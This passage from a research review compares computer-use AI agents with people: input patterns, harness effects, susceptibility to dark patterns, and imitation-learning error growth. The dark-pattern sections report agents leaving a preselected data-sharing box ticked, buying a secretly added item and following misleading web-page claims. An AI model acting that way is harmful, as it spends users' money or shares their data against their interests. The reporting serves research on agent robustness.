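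| Measure | Sighted people | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 99.1% | 78.3% | 20.0% |
| Time | 92 seconds | 325 seconds | 135 seconds |
| Mouse clicks | 19.0 | 18.0 | 41.6 |
| Drag-and-drop | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Character keys | 14.6 | 44.6 | 46.1 |
| Arrow and Tab keys | 5.5 | 22.5 | 8.8 |
| Keyboard shortcuts | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Claude clicked about as often as people did but typed far more and scrolled less than half as often. People copied and pasted a long web address, but Claude typed it out. This may be because typing is less work for a model than for a person. A model can send the whole address as one command, and the harness presses the keys.

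Claude could use keyboard shortcuts, although it never did in this test. When Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues took away the mouse, it used an average of seven per task. So when it had a mouse, it chose other actions even though it knew the shortcuts and the harness allowed them. In versions of the test that restricted the mouse or the view of the screen, the researchers also noticed that Claude often opened the Windows command prompt and typed commands instead of navigating to a folder. Commands are especially convenient under those restrictions, but the finding shows that a model may use them even without a dedicated programming tool.

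People also differed widely. One sighted participant took 40 actions to put the frying pan in the cart, 83% of them with the keyboard, while another took 291, 94% of them with the mouse. The table's averages for sighted users therefore don't describe a typical person whom an agent could copy.

The mouse-free test was meant to approximate how blind people use a computer with a screen reader, which reads the screen aloud. Claude had the same input device as the blind participants but worked differently. It pressed character keys more than three times as often as they did and arrow keys only 60% as often. Blind participants silenced the screen reader about three times per hundred actions, while Claude almost never did. Claude could still see the whole screen, so it didn't need the speech and wasn't hindered by it.

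### What the levels of description add

Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues later analysed 30 of these tasks. In their analysis, Claude resembled sighted people much more in its goals and methods than in its mouse and keyboard operations. In 96.7% of its runs, Claude's final goal was the one people most often ended with on the same task.

Claude tended to leave out side activities, such as looking for help or closing extra windows. The researchers counted 45 different goals in its recordings and 86 across the recordings of eight sighted people. Eight people would likely have more varied goals than a single agent, so these counts are weak evidence of how narrow Claude's behaviour is compared with an individual's.

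The researchers also examined what interrupts typing. In Claude's recordings, the next action was a selection, such as a click, 86% of the time and navigation 2% of the time, compared with 44% and 47% for sighted people. The researchers interpret this as a difference in how people and agents interact with an interface, but they count moving the pointer as navigation. A person has to move the pointer to a button before clicking it, while a harness can make it jump there. Some of the difference, and some of the low similarity in operations, may therefore come from the harness and not from Claude's choices.

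Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by limiting both people and agents to the keyboard. They found that tasks that took people more key presses also tended to take the agent more. The agent also tended to write more reasoning on tasks that took people longer, but this correlation was weaker. These correlations concern how much effort a task took, not which keys people and the agent pressed, so they don't show how much of the distance found in graphical interfaces comes from the input device.

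### Extra steps and long pauses

Agents don't consistently take more or fewer actions than people. The Spotify agent took fewer and Claude in Windows took more, but the studies count actions differently. The Windows recorder counts every character as a separate key press, which inflates the total for an agent that types a lot. Claude used 46 more keyboard actions and 14 fewer mouse actions per task than sighted people.

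In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) wrote down the fewest steps they thought a person would need for each task in the desktop benchmark OSWorld. They then compared these steps with the published trajectories of 16 agents. Even the leading agents took between 2.7 and 4.3 times as many steps.

This measures efficiency, not similarity to people. Real users forget where a menu is, open the wrong one and go back, so they would also take more than the minimum number of steps. An agent that took the shortest route on every task would be less like an ordinary user. But some of the extra steps have causes that a sighted person would rarely share. In one agent, 23% of errors came from failing to locate things on the screen, which could add as many as 30 steps to a single task.

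Abhyankar and colleagues also marked which actions a person could take without looking at the screen again, such as filling in several visible fields. An agent that requests a new screenshot after every action decides on each of these steps separately, which changes the rhythm of its behaviour even when it performs the same actions in the same order.

The agents were slow mainly because of calls to large models. Abhyankar and colleagues timed two of them on 39 tasks. Planning took 53% of the time in one and 75% in the other, and most of the rest went on checking results or choosing between plans. Executing actions took less than 2%. Late steps in a task could take three times as long as early ones, because each request included the history of all previous steps. The length of these pauses depends on the number of model calls and the amount of text in each, so even pauses that look like hesitation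 aren't evidence that a model has learned when people stop to think.

The success and speed figures are also dated. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of agent speed, notes that several newer models score above people on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld. Those scores don't measure whether the models' routes have become more human-like.

### How a harness turns a command into movement

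When a model outputs a click command, the harness passes the coordinates to browser automation software such as Playwright. In the simplest case, the software sends the browser the pointer's new position, then a button press, then a release. The web page receives one pointer position and a click.

When a person moves a mouse, the pointer passes through every position between its start and its target. If the page records 60 positions a second, a half-second movement produces about 30. The path is usually slightly curved, and the pointer's speed changes along it. A model could predict such paths perfectly and still not produce them, because its click command can't specify a path. FDM-1 doesn't have this limitation because it outputs mouse movements directly.

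The same applies to typing and scrolling. When the model outputs a sentence, the harness can paste it, type it one key at a time, or write it directly into the field. When the model outputs a distance to scroll, the harness can cover it in a single jump.

### Measurements of typing, scrolling and pointing

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) measured these differences on a website they built for the purpose. Fifty-six students and seven browsing agents booked a flight, shopped and replied to a forum discussion. The students did each task three times, and each agent completed 1,000 runs in total.

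The students' pointers produced a continuous stream of positions, while every agent's pointer seemed to jump to its target, with a single movement event for each click. The agents also entered text in several ways.

| Agent | How it entered text | Average time between keys | Average time each key was held |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, Atlas, Comet | Pasted it | – | – |
| Claude for Chrome | Filled the field at once | – | – |
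| Claude for Chrome, told to type | Pressed keys | Under 1 ms | Under 1 ms |
| Manus | Pressed keys | 1.4 ms | 52.9 ms |
| Browser Use | Pressed keys | 5.3 ms | 10.2 ms |
| Skyvern | Pressed keys for the last 20 characters | 9.5 ms | 11.3 ms |

The students took much longer between keys, and their timing varied more. They also often pressed one key before releasing the last.

The source code of the two open-source agents, Browser Use and Skyvern, shows where some of these patterns come from. In Skyvern, the code rather than a language model determines how text is entered. If a text is longer than 20 characters, the code inserts all but the last 20 directly, then types those with a gap of 10 milliseconds between keystrokes. Browser Use's code sets a gap of 18 milliseconds and holds each key for 1 millisecond. The website recorded different values, probably because the browser stored up the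 events and processed them in bursts. The measured typing rhythm therefore depends on both the code and the browser.

The forum task told all the agents to type with individual key presses and not to paste, and only Claude changed its method in response. The model could therefore choose between typing and filling the field, but it could not type at a human pace.

Scrolling differed in a similar way. The agents scrolled in jumps, while the students scrolled more smoothly and usually for longer. ChatGPT Agent was an exception, scrolling further and for longer than the students. Some agents jumped straight to a particular element, probably because they could locate it in the page's code. Others moved down in short stages, which suggests that they had to view each part of the page in turn.

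Manus and Skyvern pressed the delete key about as often as the students pressed delete or backspace, but probably for different reasons. People probably delete text to correct mistakes or change their wording. Manus pressed delete before entering any text, apparently to make sure the field was empty. Skyvern repeatedly typed a text, deleted it and typed a reworded version, perhaps because it was trying out several suggestions from its model.

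These differences also depend on the task. A classifier used the measurements to identify the students and each of the seven agents. It was almost always right on the kinds of task it had been trained on, with an average F1 score of 0.999, but the score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 on a kind of task it hadn't seen. The exact timings and distances therefore shouldn't be treated as fixed properties of each agent. The lower scores don't show that the agents looked human on new tasks, because some of the errors may be confusions between agents.

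### Agents that do move the pointer

*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports exceptions from recordings of six agents and 30 people on another test website. The agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that worked from screenshots moved the pointer from one click to the next and typed text character by character. On a page with a short form, they moved the pointer more than 150 pixels and pressed about 40 to 70 keys. Skyvern and AutoGen, which select page elements through Playwright, pressed almost no keys and generally moved the pointer much less.

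Skyvern submitted text on the form without producing any key presses, whereas in *FP-Agent* it typed the end of each text. The two studies gave Skyvern different models and tasks, and may have used different versions of it. Such details of typing can change without any change in what a model learned from people.

Kang and colleagues describe the screenshot-based agents' pointer movement as real, but the length of a path doesn't show whether the pointer moved the way a person would move it. A pointer that jumps between two buttons 150 pixels apart has the same recorded path length as one that moves smoothly between them in a straight line. The number of recorded positions between the buttons, the curve of the path and the pointer's speed would be more informative.

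The three open-source agents in this study provide the best evidence for the role of the harness, because they all used the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. The number of keys Browser Use pressed varied greatly between sessions, while AutoGen and Skyvern pressed almost none. The model alone can't explain this difference. The harnesses also gave the model different inputs. Browser Use gave it the page's code, AutoGen a labelled list of the page's controls, and Skyvern a screenshot with a shortened list of elements.

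On one page, a button appeared only when the pointer was over a panel. Of the six agents, only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked it. They may have found the button in the page's underlying structure without first moving the pointer over the panel. If so, the harness affected their route as well as their mouse movements, because it let them use a button that a person looking at the same page would not yet have known about.

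## Reactions to misleading and persuasive interfaces

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users towards a choice against their interests. An online florist may preselect premium shipping, so customers pay for it unless they notice and change it. A cookie notice may have a bright "Accept all" button and hide the option to refuse behind several clicks. A shop may warn that an item will soon sell out when there is no shortage.

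Designers of misleading and persuasive interfaces exploit human habits, such as skimming text, keeping default settings and hurrying when something seems scarce. An agent that learned those habits from human data might fall for the same tricks. If so, the tricks that work best on people should also work best on the agent.

### Two studies that disagree

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested six agents and 200 people recruited online. Most of the tasks took place on AI-generated websites, and the rest on saved copies of real websites that already contained dark patterns. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to add dark patterns to live shopping, food and travel websites, and tested five agents and 29 people, most of them in their twenties. Neither study told participants about the dark patterns in advance, and 25 of the 29 people in *SusBench* believed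 the dark patterns came from the websites themselves.

| | Cuvin and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 600 on generated sites, 100 on copies of real sites | 313 on 55 live sites |
| People who fell for the pattern | 31.0% (generated), 33.4% (real) | 32.5% |
| Agents that fell for it | 59.6% to 78.5% (generated), 55.0% to 71.4% (real) | 31.7% to 37.6% |

People fell for the patterns about equally often in both studies. The agents were about twice as susceptible as people in the first study but about equally susceptible in the second. Both studies used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, so the choice of models can't explain much of the disagreement.

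Guo and colleagues found no detectable overall difference in susceptibility between people and agents, but the two may still differ. For example, people changed a preselected option 44% of the time and the agents between 13% and 37% of the time, but the study had only a few dozen human attempts for each type of pattern, too few to establish a difference.

### Comparing types of pattern

Three types of pattern appear in both studies in a similar form. The table shows how often people and the average agent fell for each.

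| Type | People, Cuvin and colleagues | Agents, Cuvin and colleagues | People, Guo and colleagues | Agents, Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preselected or secretly added extras | 55% | 70% | 56% | 75% |
| Claims about what other customers do | 18% | 86% | 9% | 7% |
| Unnecessary steps presented as required | 34% | 62% | 8% | 12% |

The studies' results match closely for preselected extras, which fooled agents somewhat more often than they fooled people. The results differ most for claims of popularity (social proof). In the first study, people resisted social proof better than any other type, but it was one of the two types that agents resisted worst.

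Ranking all the dark pattern types in each study by how often they worked shows the same contrast. The rank correlation between people and the average agent is 0.92 across the nine types in SusBench and 0.14 across the six in DECEPTICON. The types that worked more often on people therefore also tended to work more often on the SusBench agents, but there was little such relationship for the DECEPTICON agents.

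### What could explain the disagreement

The mix of patterns explains part of the difference. Cuvin and colleagues included false urgency, which worked on 23% of people and 69% of agents, and obstruction, which worked on 44% of people and 94% of agents. Obstruction makes an unwanted choice easy and the alternative difficult. Guo and colleagues had no separate category for either pattern. But these two patterns made up only nine of the 100 tasks on copies of real websites, where agents were still misled about twice as often as people. That result is also evidence against attributing the difference to the artificial websites.

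The wording of the tasks is a more plausible explanation. Many SusBench tasks name an exact product or give a clear rule for choosing one, and the dark pattern then offers something the user didn't ask for. A typical social proof message claims that 99% of customers add a protection plan, next to a "No thanks" button. In one DECEPTICON task, by contrast, the user asks for "the best Air Fryer". When the instruction is this vague, a claim about one of the products can look like relevant information. Testing the same agents on the same patterns with both vague and exact instructions would show how much the wording matters.

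The two studies also score failed attempts differently. DECEPTICON counts an agent that gets stuck without triggering the pattern as not manipulated, while SusBench leaves out attempts in which the agent never responded to the pattern. Both studies tested the computer-use agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI. On 60 DECEPTICON tasks, these agents fell for the patterns 46.6% and 41.7% of the time, not far above their SusBench rates of 37.6% and 36.3%. But they also failed many of those tasks outright, and if none of the failed attempts triggered the pattern, leaving them out raises the rates to about 64% and 68%. In that case, scoring both studies the same way would widen the gap between their results.

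Guo and colleagues also count some inaction as falling for a pattern. In their hidden information tasks, a user fails by never clicking "See extra fee of the product". People failed 82% of these tasks and agents 90%. Including these failures raises both groups' totals and makes them look more alike, but not clicking a link is weak evidence of a shared habit.

### Effects of the harness

In SusBench, the harness affected which kind of advertisement Claude Sonnet 4 was worse at avoiding. In Browser Use, which supplies the page's elements along with a screenshot, the model avoided 93% of pop-up advertisements and 47% of advertisements disguised as ordinary buttons. In Anthropic's own harness, which supplies only screenshots, it avoided 66% of the pop-ups and 84% of the disguised advertisements. People avoided 86% of the pop-ups and 60% of the disguised advertisements.

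The recordings suggest why. Browser Use draws a box around each element it finds, including close buttons that are hard to see in a screenshot. But the box around a disguised advertisement could leave out the small "Advertisement" label above it, so the button looked genuine. Although the two harnesses had opposite weaknesses, the model's overall avoidance rates were similar, at 66.0% and 62.4%.

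Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, found even larger differences on four test websites. Six agents, all running on GPT-4o, fell for a single dark pattern in 12% to 72% of attempts, depending on the agent. This range is hard to reconcile with Cuvin and colleagues' conclusion that susceptibility depends mainly on the language model.

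### Why stronger agents fall more often

Cuvin and colleagues found that larger models were more susceptible. The rate for Qwen2.5-VL rose from around 40% with 3 billion parameters to 74% with 72 billion. Allowing Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason for up to 16,384 tokens instead of 256 raised its rate from about 38% to 71%. More reasoning raised the rate for OpenAI's o3 only from 67% to 70%. For Qwen and Gemini, the more capable version was further from the human rate of 31%.

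Weak agents may fail before a pattern can affect them. The smallest Qwen model completed only 12% of its tasks. Ersoy and colleagues watched 50 recordings in which weak agents failed the task without falling for the pattern. In most, the agent got stuck or stopped before reaching the point where the pattern could work, such as the checkout.

This doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Ersoy and colleagues found that, in completed attempts, the two most susceptible agents fell for the pattern 72% and 77% of the time, while the three weakest did so 22% to 31% of the time. But the weak agents may have completed mainly the tasks with less effective patterns, so a fair comparison would use only tasks that every agent can complete when no pattern is present.

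An example from Cuvin and colleagues shows how longer reasoning can do harm. A pop-up urged the agent to buy Air Fryer B before it was gone. When Gemini could reason only briefly, it dismissed the pop-up as "classic marketing", closed it and bought a different air fryer. When it could reason for longer, it also closed the pop-up, but later recalled the message as a possible sign of a good product and bought Air Fryer B.

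### Obeying the screen or pursuing the task

Cuvin and colleagues suggest that one reason obstruction and social proof work so well on agents is that post-training teaches models to follow instructions, including those on a web page. But if agents generally obeyed messages on web pages, they should also have done so in SusBench, where they declined 93% of the offers backed by fake social proof and 91% of those worded to make them feel guilty for refusing.

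Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, propose instead that agents pursue the task too narrowly. They gave six agents and 22 people tasks on 16 websites, each with one dark pattern, and compared the reasons behind their choices. In one task, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 noticed that a box for sharing personal information was already ticked, but left it because the task didn't require changing it. In another, the website had secretly added a duplicate item to the cart. Claude 3.7 noticed it and went to the checkout anyway, while 70% of people avoided buying it.

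This explanation fits the SusBench results well. Clicking "No thanks" takes no more effort than accepting, so an agent focused on its task has no reason to accept an offer it doesn't need. Unticking a box or opening a hidden notice takes an extra step that doesn't advance the task. Obstruction also fits, since the misleading option is often the quickest way forward.

It doesn't explain why agents fell for urgency and social proof in DECEPTICON, where choosing another product could be just as easy. Their written reasoning suggests that they sometimes believed the claims. In one case, two air fryers cost the same, but the agent chose the one listed with a much higher original price because the supposed discount made it look like better value. A third explanation, for trick questions, is faulty logic. One agent identified a double negative about sharing data as deceptive but still chose the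 answer that allowed the sharing.

The effects of warnings also suggest more than one cause. When Cuvin and colleagues added a description of common dark patterns to four agents' instructions, the average rate fell from 75% to 63%. Telling the agents which type of pattern was present and how to avoid it lowered the rate to 46%. Both kinds of warning helped most with urgency and social proof. Patterns that take several steps to avoid remained harder, as expected if a warning makes an agent doubt a claim but doesn't stop it from taking the shortest route.

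### Different reasons for similar mistakes

In the study by Tang and colleagues, people and agents had trouble with many of the same patterns, including preselected options, trick questions and hidden information. Both groups usually resisted urgency, social proof and shaming. But people explained their mistakes by habit, saying they had scanned pages for anything that stood out or accepted an optional registration because other websites had required one. Participants in SusBench likewise described closing pop-ups by reflex, without reading them, a habit that protects people from obvious sales pitches but not from preselected options.

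A hurried person and an agent focused on its task can therefore resist or fall for the same patterns for different reasons. Most of the agents also avoided many patterns without mentioning them. GPT-4o, for example, avoided an emotionally manipulative offer because it picked the first item at a reasonable price. The reasons people and models give are imperfect evidence, since they may not have caused the choices. OpenAI's agent gave its reasons only after the task, and people gave theirs in interviews afterwards.

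Tang and colleagues argue that the agents' narrowness comes partly from human demonstrations, which record clicks but rarely a user's hesitation over odd wording or a search through the small print. An agent trained on them would learn to click through without learning when to be careful. This is plausible, but they didn't examine the agents' training data, and rewarding an agent only for finishing tasks could have the same effect. Researchers could test the idea by training copies of one model on demonstrations from either careful or careless users, then comparing how often each copy changes a preselected option.

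The two agents built specifically for computer use, from Anthropic and OpenAI, sometimes stopped to ask the user before agreeing to terms or sharing information, which Tang and colleagues attribute to deliberate safeguards. Guo and colleagues replaced the user with an automatic reply that approved requests for permission, so their results may understate how well OpenAI's agent protects users who are available to answer.

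### Position, price, ratings and defaults

Interfaces also influence choices in ways that aren't deceptive. A nudge, such as a "best seller" label, is a small change in how options appear that makes one more likely to be chosen without ruling out the others.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared how 17 models and 30 people chose between the same pairs of products. In people, the order of the products changed the probability of choosing one by 4 percentage points, ratings by 5, price by 9.4 and nudges by 9.9. The effects in agents were often three to ten times as large as in people, and some exceeded 90 points.

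Such a large difference in choices can come from a much smaller difference in preference. Suppose a better rating raises the share of people who choose a product from 45% to 55%. An agent that always picks the option it slightly prefers could switch from never choosing the product to always choosing it. Most of the models ran at a setting that strongly favours their most likely output, and the products in each pair had similar prices and ratings. An agent could therefore respond to the same information as people but much more consistently. The conditions also differed, because people chose in a simple two-option interface while the agents read the code of two product pages.

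*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) estimates how a product's position and labels affect an agent's purchases. In September 2025, an "overall pick" label multiplied the odds of a purchase by about nine, and a place in the top row roughly doubled them. A label suggesting scarcity and a "sponsored" label each reduced the odds by about 20%. Guo and colleagues cite a human experiment in which countdown timers and low-stock messages instead increased purchases. The two experiments used different shops and messages, so the contrast is only suggestive.

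The agent still favoured the top row when told to ignore position, though less strongly. In the default setting, the effect of the top row had also almost doubled since August on the scale used for the estimates. The size of the effect at any one time is therefore a poor guide to what an agent learned from people.

Newer models also respond to nudges. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) adapts an earlier experiment on human shoppers to test six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each of 3,600 simulated shoppers chose one product from each of six categories in an online grocery store. Some saw a preselected product, some saw a message about other people's choices, and the rest saw neither. Both nudges changed what the agents bought.

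More reasoning weakened the effect of preselection, mainly in the larger models, but strengthened that of social influence, mainly in the smaller ones. This refines the result from Cuvin and colleagues by suggesting that reasoning helps against some influences and not others. An agent that thinks longer has more opportunity both to question a default and to treat other people's choices as evidence.

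The first half of this result resembles a common account of human judgement, in which defaults work mainly on people who decide quickly and automatically. Halimeh and colleagues compare only observable behaviour and don't claim that the models think as people do. Their experiment varied how much the models reasoned but not their training data, so it can't show whether the models learned their response to defaults from people.

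## Why small imitation errors grow over a long task

An agent can imitate people well on almost every screen and still fail most long tasks. Unlike a model in a next-click test, an agent working alone has to continue from whatever screen its mistake produced.

Suppose an agent learns to buy a kettle by imitating people who always set a sensible price limit. If the agent sets the limit too low, it gets an empty list of products. None of the demonstrations shows an empty list, so the agent has nothing to imitate and is more likely to make a second mistake. This problem, in which an imitator's own errors lead it to situations the demonstrators never encountered, is called covariate shift.

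### The quadratic bound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the harm from such errors can grow with the square of the task's length. In a simple version of the argument, an agent trained by behaviour cloning on a task of $T$ steps makes an error with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step in familiar situations. In the worst case, its first error spoils that step and every later one.

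If the first error comes at step $t$, it spoils $T-t+1$ steps. The probability that it comes at that step is at most $\varepsilon$, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

An agent that errs on 2% of steps has a $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%, chance of finishing a 50-step task without an error. The bound on spoiled steps is 25.5, just over half the task.

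The bound is too pessimistic because it counts the full 2% at every step, even though the first error may already have happened. If the errors are independent, step $t$ escapes only if the agent got all of the first $t$ steps right. The exact worst-case expectation is therefore

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right] \approx 18.8$$

If the agent could undo each error at once, the expected cost would be $\varepsilon T$, which is one step.

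The quadratic growth is clearest when errors are rare. With an error rate of 0.1%, doubling the task from 50 to 100 steps roughly quadruples the bound, from 1.3 to 5.1 spoiled steps.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound as $T^2\varepsilon$, about twice as large. Their $\varepsilon$ is an average over all steps, so the bound must cover an agent that makes most of its errors at the start, when each one does the most damage. They point out that in some problems the cost does grow with the square of $T$, so no better general bound exists for a given $\varepsilon$.

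### Recovering from errors

Errors in most software do less damage than in this worst case, because users can press Back or undo a change. Ross and colleagues define $u$ as the most extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. The expected extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$, a bound that grows in proportion to the task's length if $u$ stays fixed. If no error adds more than three steps, the agent in the example takes at most three extra steps on average.

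However, this result requires the error rate to be $\varepsilon$ in the situations the agent reaches, not just in those from the demonstrations. A Back button doesn't help an agent that hasn't learned when to press it. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a controller to play Super Mario Bros. by copying a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The controller often got stuck right against an obstacle, and extra demonstrations didn't improve its performance, because the planner had never been in that position.

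Demonstrations that include mistakes and corrections can show a model how to recover from errors. Gupta and colleagues suggested that people's detours make their recordings harder to learn from, but those detours may also be the only examples of how to return from a wrong page. Developers lose these examples when they ask workers to redo failed recordings, or when they train on tutorials whose presenters edited out their mistakes.

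Keeping the mistakes in the training data also has a drawback, because a cloned model reproduces its demonstrators' hesitation and poor choices (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). One solution is to show the model the mistake but train it only on the correction.

### When length matters less, and when it matters more

The classic argument takes the error rate as given. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) instead asked how it depends on the data. A longer demonstration contains more steps to learn from, so the error rate per step may fall as tasks get longer.

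If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, cloning with the negative log-likelihood limits the probability that the imitator departs from the demonstrator anywhere in the task. The limit depends on the number of demonstrations and the complexity of the possible models, but not directly on the task's length. If the limit is 10%, then even if a departure spoils the whole task, the expected number of spoiled steps is at most 5 in a 50-step task and 10 in a 100-step task. This maximum grows in proportion to the task's length, not with its square.

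The result depends on conditions that may not hold when a model imitates people. The model must be able to represent the demonstrator's behaviour exactly, and it must use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. If the demonstrator's choices are partly random, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length in the worst case.

Variation in people's choices matters here only if it affects the outcome. If some shoppers use the search box and others use the menu, and both groups do equally well, the variation does not add to this loss in performance.

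Foster and colleagues tested the theory with neural networks that imitated other networks of the same design. In a walking simulation and an Atari game, the imitator's loss of performance did not grow significantly with task length. It did grow in a text task that required closing brackets in the right order. The researchers attribute this growth to the more complex behaviour needed for longer sequences. Because both networks had the same design, the imitator could represent the demonstrator's behaviour, but nobody can guarantee this when the demonstrator is a person.

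Errors can also grow much faster than the classic bound suggests. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) studied actions that can take any value in a range, such as the force applied by a robot's motor. They proved that an imitator's error when performing the task can become exponentially larger than its error on the demonstrations as the task gets longer, even in a stable system, where the effect of a single disturbance fades quickly.

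An imitator can match a discrete action exactly, but its continuous actions will nearly always be slightly off. In the worst case, the demonstrations are consistent with two different systems, and the behaviour that works in one destabilises the other. An imitator that can't tell which system it is in may then amplify its own small errors.

The proof applies to simple imitators whose actions change smoothly with the situation. More complex ones can avoid the problem, for example by choosing several actions at once and carrying them all out before observing the situation again. Sufficiently varied demonstrations also help.

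Most of a GUI agent's clicks resemble the discrete case, since clicking anywhere inside a button has the same effect. Drawing a line or dragging an object into place is closer to the continuous case.

### Asking the demonstrator about the learner's mistakes

Ross and colleagues introduced a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects demonstrations for the situations the learner actually reaches. It works as follows:

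1. The demonstrator performs the task, and the model learns to copy the recorded actions.
2. The model attempts the task itself.
3. For each situation the model reached, the demonstrator gives the action they would have taken.
4. The developers add these answers to all the earlier data, retrain the model and return to step 2.

In early rounds, the demonstrator can take some of the actions so that a weak model doesn't spend the whole attempt in useless situations. With enough rounds, the expected extra cost is at most about $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate of the best available model in the situations visited during training.

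In one test, a person demonstrated how to steer a kart in a racing game. A controller trained only on the person's laps kept falling off the track, no matter how many laps it was given, because the laps were all very similar. With DAgger, the controller stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about one lap each.

In another test, closer to how language models write, a program read handwritten words one letter at a time, using the previous letter as a clue. It identified 83.6% of letters correctly when the previous letter was always right during training. Accuracy rose to 85.5% when the program trained with its own guesses as the previous letter, including the wrong ones.

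Training a web agent with DAgger would take a lot of human work if people were the demonstrators. For each action the agent took, someone would have to study the task, the screen and the earlier steps, then choose what to do. Their choice might also differ from what they would have done in a session of their own.

### Evidence from language-model agents

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (2025), Lauffer, Deng and colleagues measured drift in two models that fix software bugs, a task that can take up to 80 turns. The models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, had learned by behaviour cloning from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers ran both models and Claude on ten bugs, then converted the history at each turn into a list of 4,096 numbers to measure how far apart the histories were.

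The distance between the students and Claude dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising steadily. Random subsets of Claude's own runs stayed close together, so ordinary variation doesn't explain the gap. Some of the growth may reflect style, because each turn adds more of the student's own wording to the history. The distance also doesn't measure how many of the differences are mistakes.

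To counter the drift, Lauffer and colleagues had the student model begin each task and a stronger model take over at a random point in the first 30 turns. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug before the stronger model found and fixed it. The researchers discarded runs that failed the software's tests or were very repetitive, then trained the student only on the stronger model's part of the remaining runs. They call the combined runs on-policy expert corrections.

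The students were tested on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. The larger student initially solved 31.2%. Training on 3,000 additional complete runs by Claude raised this to 36.0%, while training on 961 corrections and 961 complete runs raised it to 39.0% with about a third fewer examples. With 2,000 complete runs and the same 961 corrections, the student reached 40.0%.

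When the researchers also trained the larger student on its own part of the corrected runs, its score fell from 40.0% to 31.8%, losing almost all of the gain. This supports showing a model its mistakes without training it to repeat them, although the same change made no difference to the smaller student.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stayed closer to the original method. At each turn, their system randomly picked either the student or a teacher model to act, and it picked the teacher less often as training continued. The teacher also gave its preferred action at every turn, and the student learned from those actions. They trained students with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using a 30-billion-parameter coding model as the teacher.

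The table shows the share of 466 SWE-bench Verified problems each student solved. In on-policy distillation, one of the alternatives, the student works alone and the teacher's probabilities guide each token the student writes.

| Training method | 4-billion student | 8-billion student |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Imitation of the teacher's complete runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
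| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Student and teacher mixed turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Mixing turn by turn beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 points (18 problems) for one student and 3.6 points (17 problems) for the other. Chance could explain part of each difference, but the methods ranked in the same order for both students.

Li and colleagues also measured how far the smaller student's token probabilities were from the teacher's in situations the student had reached by itself. With ordinary imitation, the gap first fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, but more training on the teacher's runs raised it again to about 0.126. With either kind of mixed run, the gap stayed near 0.10. This is more direct evidence of covariate shift than the growing distance between histories, because it compares the two models in the same situations.

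Both studies used stronger language models rather than people as demonstrators. A model can answer thousands of questions about a student's mistakes cheaply and consistently. Lauffer and colleagues suggest their method could also use human experts, but neither study tested this or measured whether the corrected agents behaved more like people.

### Learning the wrong cause

An imitator can also fail because recordings show what people did but not why they did it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a model that learns to drive from video of the windscreen and dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model can predict braking in the recordings by watching the light, but on the road it won't brake for a pedestrian, because the light only comes on after it brakes. A model that can't see the dashboard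 has to learn to respond to the pedestrian, so it drives better.

A web agent could make a similar mistake. Many websites highlight a button when the pointer is over it. If each training screenshot is taken just before a person clicks, the right button is already highlighted, and a model could learn to click whatever is highlighted. It would predict clicks in new recordings almost perfectly. In use, no button would be highlighted until the model chose one, and it wouldn't have learned how to choose.

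A model can therefore predict actions better but perform worse. de Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic driving game in which one model saw the car's recent path and another didn't. The model that saw the path predicted the demonstrator's actions better, but covered about half the distance and needed more than twice as many interventions. A web agent's accuracy on recorded clicks could mislead developers in the same way.

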